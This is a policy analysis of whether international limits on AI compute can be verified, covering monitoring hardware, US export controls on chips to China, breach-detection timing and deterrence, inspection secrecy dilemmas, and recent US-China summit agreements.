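Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that rules on what data centers compute were not yet verifiable, but could become so within about five years if governments made a serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. They estimate that external devices could take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features on chips would take years.

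Several months seems optimistic for the whole world. Baker and colleagues say precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would now mean tens of millions of devices. Monitoring each 72-chip rack instead would take about 280,000 devices for the 20 million chips shipped by late 2025, but the results would be less precise.

Funding has also been limited. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for secure monitoring hardware in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on compute. They conclude that states could use the human layers with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers develop and test them much further. The power studies of late 2026 are part of that work, but all of them used simulations or small numbers of chips.

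Ansari argues that the methods a treaty between rivals needs most are the least mature, and that by the time those methods are ready, chip manufacturing may no longer depend on so few companies.

### When inference becomes the concern

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that training is dangerous and inference is not. If existing models can do advanced AI research by themselves, that assumption is wrong. A power meter would correctly show that a data center was only running inference, but that inference could be AI research, and slow links between chips would not hinder it. Inspectors would need to know which model was running, how many copies there were and what they were doing.

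Identifying the model is the easiest of these tasks. A chip with Confidential Computing could sign each answer to certify which model produced it. Because the hardware already exists in commercial data centers, *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply with such a requirement within two to three years. They would mainly need to build the feature into the services that customers use. The security flaws described above would still matter. As a separate check, inspectors could use a network tap and re-run a sample of requests on the approved model.

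Counting copies of a model is harder, because anyone who obtains its weights can run it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few highly secure, closely monitored data centers. This could work for new models, but not for models whose weights are already public.

Judging what the copies of a model are doing is the hardest task. The same approved model might fix a customer's software and later improve a training algorithm, and the code it writes may look similar. Inspectors would have to examine the requests sent to the model and its answers, which contain companies' trade secrets and users' private conversations. Scher and Thiergart suggest automatic filters like those that AI companies already use to detect misuse. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI auditors that would read the records, report only whether the work complied, and then have their memory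 erased. They say it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

Governments could limit how many chip-hours a company may spend on its most capable models instead of judging each task. Inspectors would then need only to identify the model and get an accurate total of the chip-hours spent on it. But like a capacity limit, this would also restrict harmless uses.

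## How have actual controls on computing capacity worked?

No treaty limits AI compute, so the best evidence on whether governments can restrict it comes from US export controls. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell advanced AI chips to China. The United States restricts what other countries can buy but accepts no limit on its own companies' computing capacity.

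The policy has changed direction several times since 2025:

| Date | US action | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with national caps | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
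| January 2026 | Opens the way for sales of some advanced chips to China | Looser |
| Early November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to January 2027 | Looser |
| Mid-November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad | Tighter |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the closest thing so far to a national capacity limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. How easily a buyer could get chips depended on its country:

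| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Germany | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore | National cap on imports |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia | Officials would refuse most applications |

The rule measured the caps in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that gives:

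989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is almost the same. TPP therefore avoids the confusion over numerical precision that makes China's official totals hard to interpret. However, like H100-equivalents, TPP leaves out memory.

Each capped country could import 790 million TPP through 2027:

790 million ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

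Some shipments fell outside the national caps. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, an exception for small orders let buyers outside the embargoed countries get limited amounts of compute. American and allied companies could also apply for a single authorization to build data centers around the world, and companies from other countries could apply to build in specified places. The caps would therefore have restricted buyers without such an authorization the most.

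A cap of 50,000 H100s is small by industry standards. Colossus 2 alone has about 22 times that capacity. But a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could still have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months, under the assumptions of the earlier worked example. The cap also applied only to new imports, not to chips a country already had.

A fixed cap becomes more restrictive as the industry grows. At the end of 2025, 50,000 H100s were about 0.25% of the world's AI compute. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, the same number of chips would be 0.04% by the end of 2027. Countries under the cap would have fallen further behind each year even if they used their full allowance.

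Chip companies and US allies protested. Many friendly countries, including some European Union members, were capped while their neighbors were exempt. The companies complained about the paperwork and warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its export rule for AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate the Trump administration, and had advised companies to start preparing.

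The AI Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence about whether a national cap would hold, but it does show that officials can write one, with a workable unit and a number for each country. The difficulty was political, and it arose even though the rule placed no cap on the United States.

### Selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the controls on China itself. Until then, officials had applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless there was a strong reason to approve it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change to case-by-case review for certain chips, which coincided with higher US tariffs on chips of the same performance.

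The new policy covers Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The H200 performs calculations as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets several conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and already be on sale in the United States.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers.
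- The chips must undergo testing before export.
- The seller must check who will use the chips remotely.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule's fixed cap, the limit of half the American volume rises and falls with American purchases, so officials don't have to forecast how fast the industry will grow. In this respect it resembles the ratios of the Washington Naval Treaty. But it restricts only shipments of certain chips, so it does not hold China's total compute to any fixed share of America's.

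### Renting chips abroad

For years, US law controlled where chips went but not who used them remotely. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing time through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Renting became China's largest source of AI compute, providing more than a third of the total by ChinaTalk's estimate.

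The US government moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies, or to companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

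Morrison Foerster give the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million TPP:

12 million ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

On the same assumptions, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but only 39 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the Scher draft would ban training. The 760-H100 threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct the largest training runs but not smaller ones. Data centers that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

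The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The bureau will review applications case by case, so some of this business may continue.

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in other countries.

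Private companies do much of the checking. Exporters, data centers and chip factories must investigate their customers and their customers' indirect owners. This costs the government little, but a cloud company has a financial reason not to look too closely at a large customer.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be the hardest part to enforce. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show each user, and train them on the same kinds of chips as other AI models. To apply the exemption, someone has to find out what a customer is computing. A power meter could show that training was under way, but probably not whether the model was meant to recommend videos or write software. A treaty that permitted some uses of compute and forbade others would have the same problem.

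The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen with one of the bureau's rules. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell how much rented compute Chinese companies will lose.

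### Megaspeed and slow enforcement

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 Nvidia chips that Nvidia could not find at its sites, shows how long enforcement can take. ChinaTechNews gives the official timeline in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US officials open an investigation |
| May 2025 | They ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
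| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean officials inspect a site |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies |

Megaspeed is now on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. American companies need a license to sell it any technology, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The official reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or will become involved in diversion, not a finding that they diverted chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

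Part of the delay may have been political. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau, and that the listing then stalled for months.

In some ways this was an easy case, because Nvidia had sales records, Singapore's government cooperated, and officials could visit a site. Officials still took about two years to act. At recent rates, the world's AI compute grows roughly sixfold in that time. The blacklisting applies only to future sales, so it does not recover the missing chips, which are about as many as the Diffusion Rule would have let a country import in three years.

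Another weakness of blacklists is that a listed company may have affiliates that can still buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in September 2025 by extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended the change within two months. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

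### Do controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. According to Rhodium Group, many of them, including Anthropic, worry about AI systems that could soon build their own successors. They say American companies can slow down and take precautions only if China slows down too.

Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and would prefer to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, which is a reason for caution about its argument but does not make it wrong.

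Rhodium Group compares two possible policies. Under a transactional policy, the United States would let Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. Under robust enforcement, it would restrict remote access, crack down on smuggling and reverse its policy on H200 sales. The table shows how many times larger the compute installed in the United States would be than all the compute available to Chinese companies:

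| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections depend on assumptions about Chinese factories that nobody can yet check. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone. Without robust enforcement, it projects a sixfold or sevenfold gap in 2027.

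A gap like this is easier to judge when expressed as a delay. If compute in both countries doubles every nine months, a country with a sixth of its rival's compute is about 23 months behind, and a country with a twelfth is about 32 months behind. Doubling the gap adds nine months to the delay. That could be valuable if the next few years are decisive, but it would not stop China from eventually reaching any particular level of compute.

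If the critics are completely right, strict controls make Chinese chip production grow quickly, while continued access would have kept it slow. Under the projections, strict controls would then give the United States a larger lead in 2027 than continued access would, but the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. In every other combination of growth rates, strict controls leave a larger gap in both years. On these figures, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the long-term benefit of controls, but it couldn't make them backfire by 2030.

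Huawei's turn to a separate manufacturing chain is some evidence that controls encourage self-reliance, but loosening them may not reverse this trend. Rhodium Group reports that the Chinese government is trying to build up its own industry by doing without American chips, and expects this effort to continue. If Chinese leaders want independence whatever the United States does, selling them more chips gives them extra compute in the meantime and little reason to abandon that goal.

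Foreign sales records don't cover chips that China makes itself. If a policy kept the compute gap at fivefold but moved production to China, outsiders would know less about where the chips were, a drawback of self-reliance that the comparison of total compute leaves out.

### When both sides have to accept the limit

Export controls have probably reduced China's compute, but they have not capped it. ChinaTalk estimates that rented and smuggled chips together made up about half of the total. Companies would be under the same pressure to get around a mutual limit, so it would have to cover chips that a country's companies use abroad as well as those on its own territory.

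Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are weaker evidence of whether China would honor a treaty. China never agreed to the controls and gains nothing from them, and dealers can legally sell restricted chips there. Under a mutual limit, the Chinese government would have promised to stop such sales in exchange for limits on American companies. It could still cheat, but it would lose those limits if other countries found out and withdrew.

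The controls also provide no evidence about whether the United States would limit its own computing capacity. Even the Diffusion Rule, the strictest of them, left American companies free to build as much as they liked at home. Chip companies and allied governments helped defeat that rule within four months, although it restricted only sales abroad. A limit on domestic data centers would affect much more of the industry's business and would probably meet stronger opposition.

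Enforcing a mutual limit would also require information that export controls don't provide. China and the United States would each have to declare their production and let foreigners check it.

Frequent policy changes would also be a problem for a treaty. The United States could drop the Diffusion Rule with a press release because no other country had given anything up in exchange. If China had closed factories or destroyed chips in return for an American cap, a reversal two days before the cap took effect would have left China worse off than if it had never agreed.

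## Would a breach be caught in time, and would states accept inspection?

Monitoring protects an agreement only if it leaves time to act. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Early warning requires close and continuous inspection, which governments are least willing to allow.

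### The timing test

An agreement can stop a violation if:

detection delay + response time < breakout time

Detection delay is the time from the decision to break the limit until inspectors are sure enough to report it. Response time is how long other governments then need to stop the violation. Breakout time is the time from the same decision until the violator has what the limit is meant to stop it from getting.

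The table applies the test to a ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses the assumptions of the earlier worked example, in which 100,000 H100s need 29 days for a run of that size.

| How a country breaks the ban | Breakout time | Detection delay | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects 100,000 H100s at declared sites | 29 days | About a day, if power meters work as well as in simulations | Four weeks |
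| Redirects 1 million H100s at declared sites | 3 days | About a day | Two days |
| Builds an undeclared site for 100,000 H100s | More than a year | Months, if satellites show the construction | Several months or more |
| Withdraws openly with 1 million H100s | 3 days | None | Three days |

#### Redirected chips

Declared sites have the best monitoring but leave the least time. An alarm from a power meter is not proof, so inspectors would have to rule out innocent explanations before governments decided what to do. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspected site. If a compute treaty copied that procedure and detection took one day, the total would be 25 days. The largest number of H100s a country could hold without being able to finish first is:

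10²⁶ ÷ (25 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 117,000

This is about a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. If detection and response together took only five days, the country could hold five times as many chips, or about 585,000. Governments could therefore accept faster procedures instead of deeper cuts. Under the Scher draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the 25-day procedure would work only for countries with fewer than about 1,200 H100s.

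Five days is too short for ordinary diplomacy. The parties would have to agree in advance that certain evidence triggers an immediate pause, and perhaps let inspectors cut the power themselves. False alarms would then interrupt paying customers' work. This arrangement could stop a company, because its own government would enforce the pause. But a government that had ordered the run could send the inspectors away, which would amount to openly withdrawing from the agreement.

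#### A new undeclared site

If a violator must first build a data center, inspectors have at least a year to detect it. A site for 100,000 H100s is also far above the size below which satellites start to miss data centers, though a determined state might still conceal it. The danger is greater if an undeclared site already existed when the agreement began, because inspectors would then have only the length of the training run to find it.

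Parshall aims to find undeclared sites within two years, and derives this target from the pace of progress. A developer gains nothing from a very long run, because another developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. The longest run worth starting is:

1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware value + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

Parshall assumes that a strict treaty would slow these to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. Compounded continuously, the three rates add up to about 0.49 a year, which makes the longest worthwhile run 740 days. Without a treaty, hardware value improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Those two rates alone would shorten the longest worthwhile run to less than nine months. The violator would then need about three times as many chips to do the same work, and that many chips would be harder to hide.

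Random inspections can also find a hidden site well before the deadline. The earlier example had 130 small hidden sites and enough visits for a 95% chance of finding one within two years. If inspectors spread those visits evenly, they would have a 78% chance of finding a site in the first year, with half of the run left.

#### Open withdrawal

If a country announces its withdrawal, other countries no longer need to detect a breach, but inspections there end. The country can then use its existing chips within days. It can also begin to add capacity, but this is slower because new data centers take a year or more to build and other countries can refuse to sell it chips. That refusal would matter less to a country with its own chip factories.

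Withdrawal is the hardest case under any agreement that leaves large clusters in place, because better monitoring can't give other countries any more time to respond. Only a longer breakout time would help. Countries could lengthen it by holding fewer chips, keeping some in sealed storage, or connecting groups of chips with slow links that they would have to replace before a large run. A required notice period would help only if the departing country honored it.

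Other countries could also respond by resuming their own training. If they had kept a similar number of chips, they could complete an equivalent run within days, so the violator's lead would be short. That would be enough for an agreement meant to keep rivals level, but it would not help one meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, because the response would soon produce a second one.

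### When does cheating pay?

A state may obey a limit it could break if it expects to lose by cheating. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch the violation in time. The state receives the gain if they fail and suffers the penalty if they succeed, so on average cheating loses when:

(1 − *p*) × gain < *p* × penalty

Rearranged, this is:

*p* > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of detection must exceed |
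|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

In simulations, the power-meter test caught 87% of disguised training runs within a day. That would deter a state that stood to gain up to 6.7 times the penalty. If staff independently reported half of all violations, the combined chance of detection would rise to 93.5%, enough to deter a state that stood to gain up to 14 times the penalty. These figures depend on how accurate the simulations are, and a state acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be lower.

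The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating loses its gain. If inspectors catch it too late, the state suffers the penalty but keeps the model. Cheating then leaves it worse off only if the gain is less than *p* × penalty, which can't happen if the gain exceeds the penalty, even when detection is certain. An agreement that fails the timing test therefore needs a penalty larger than anything the violator could gain.

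The condition is harder to meet if a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that the first country to build a certain kind of AI will permanently dominate the others. Such a government will see the gain as enormous, and it may also expect a smaller penalty, because a dominant country could ignore sanctions. Daley adds that a country in the lead would then have no reason to join even a limited monitoring agreement, though the country behind might welcome one. The condition is easier to meet if a government expects to lose control of such a system, because it then has little to gain from building it first.

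The penalty also has to be credible, because even near-certain detection will not deter a state that expects no penalty. Dodge and Hochberg point to the Versailles Treaty, which limited German armaments after the First World War. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. Daley suggests graduated consequences agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access. Small penalties would be easier for governments to carry out but would not deter a state that expected a large gain. Cutting off trade between the United States and China would be a serious penalty, but it would also hurt the country that imposed it.

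### What inspectors learn by looking

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same transparency can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is both enough to reassure one side and safe enough for the other. Reassurance and safety are hardest to reconcile when satellites and spies can't show whether a state is complying, and inspectors have to enter places where both permitted and prohibited work go on.

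A single cluster in a large AI data center may serve businesses, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. They could also learn from the answers how fast the country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

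Even simple summaries can reveal sensitive information. Daley notes that regular compliance reports could reveal the rhythm of a company's experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and could keep the data to analyze again years later with better AI. The timing test makes this worse because inspectors who must raise an alarm within a day need a constant stream of data rather than an annual visit.

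#### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

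According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, and adds that participants sometimes used real technical doubts for political ends. For example, a country could muffle an underground explosion under certain conditions. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

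A compute agreement could easily lead to the same dispute. Parshall estimates that finding a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run would take between 2,700 and 6,700 inspections a year, depending on the assumptions. A supporter of the agreement could honestly cite the lower number and an opponent the higher one, but neither could show how much risk of failure is acceptable.

#### How doubt feeds on itself

Daley's main argument is that these difficulties reinforce each other:

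1. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see.
2. The restrictions leave the other side less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitoring system can make agreement less likely. AI tools that help inspectors recognize a prohibited run also help them extract secrets from harmless-looking data. The inspected country then assumes the worst about what its data reveals and offers less of it.

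The cycle is plausible, but it doesn't always prevent inspection. Chemical companies, for example, accept inspectors within agreed limits. Data centers are harder to inspect because a brief visit reveals little about what their chips have computed.

#### Daley's remedies

Daley first proposes what he calls filterability. Monitoring should produce the answer to a compliance question and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Engineers would test how much information leaks if inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. The network tap that sends inspectors only hashes is an attempt at such a design.

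Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Daley cautions that this does not show a whole system could withstand a hostile state, and no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

He would also test objections before they can be used for political ends. Researchers would agree on the threat in advance, disclose their funders, publish the range of uncertainty and have others repeat the work. A panel would handle sensitive tests in secret and release only its conclusions. Both governments would have to trust the panel for its results to settle any objection.

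Joint technical work could begin before any negotiation. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley accepts that AI is moving too fast for such a long process, and proposes short rounds of testing that national agencies or unofficial groups could start separately. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle of secrecy and doubt but not end it.

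### Is there a bargain to be made with China?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and will take part only if it expects an advantage over the United States. They call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible" and see "essentially zero" likelihood that a treaty would restrain advanced work in autocratic countries. They think the United States should deny China the inputs it needs instead of negotiating.

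Dodge and Hochberg's evidence supports distrust better than it supports those near-certainties. Inspectors verified the Iran deal's main limits for several years, even though Iran was an adversary. A state that joins an agreement out of self-interest may comply for the same reason, as long as cheating would leave it worse off. Their case is stronger for compute specifically, because the methods for checking what chips are doing are still immature.

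Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take a similar view of China's interests but reach a different conclusion. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions that would hold China back ("throttling") to secure a mutual deal. Restrictions are therefore a bargaining tool in their proposal, rather than the policy itself as in Dodge and Hochberg's.

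The choice of limit matters a great deal if Goldstein and Salib are right. A freeze on each country's chips would preserve the American lead, since the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Japan accepted a lower ceiling than the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty but later withdrew. A shared threshold for training runs would apply equally to both countries, though the one with more chips could still run more models and experiments.

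China also has to fear the threatened restrictions. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, American bargaining power is greatest now and will weaken as China builds its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He thought China was probably still many years behind. Chinese companies rely heavily on rented chips, so restricting those would probably hurt more than restricting H200s.

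The United States would also have to convince China that it would lift the restrictions if China complied. Its frequent changes to chip policy since 2025 make that difficult.

Daley examines a smaller bargain that might be easier to reach. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a jointly run technical body monitor them, but neither would have to stop. This would reduce the risk of surprise without slowing anyone down. He thinks the deal is most likely to appeal when neither side is confident that a temporary lead would last. It would disappoint people who want a limit, but it would let both countries test their monitoring when a mistake would do less harm.

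### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Diplomats have not yet reached even this smaller bargain. Agreements between American and Chinese leaders so far cover how they communicate and how they use AI, not how much compute each country has.

| Meeting | Agreement on AI |
|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | A human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A channel for handling AI-related incidents |
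| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student-contest essay, starts from the Lima agreement and argues for further cooperation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reports that the United States and China also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, but describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

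The Shenzhen meeting took place on November 19, 2026, three days after the United States tightened its rules on rented chips. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

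China's published account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The report doesn't mention the military agreement that Bessent described, any limit on compute, or any inspection of data centers.

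Xi has also made broader proposals, calling for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A year earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a way for Beijing to write the rules. These proposals could reflect a sincere interest in safety, a wish to slow the leading country down, or both. China could give better evidence of its intentions by offering to let foreigners check something, even on a small scale.

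Some Chinese officials and advisers may also draw a different lesson from the Cold War than American ones do. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall opinion column, recounts the columnist's conversation with a counterpart in Beijing. Told that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is one remark by an unnamed person, but a government that holds this view will suspect that an arms control offer is meant to weaken it.

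The United States is no more open to a treaty. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That does not rule out a deal between two countries, and Xinhua reported that he called for cooperation with China on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. But he would have to accept foreign inspectors in American data centers, and neither president has publicly offered to admit inspectors to his own country's.

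The presidents also left their dispute over chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.
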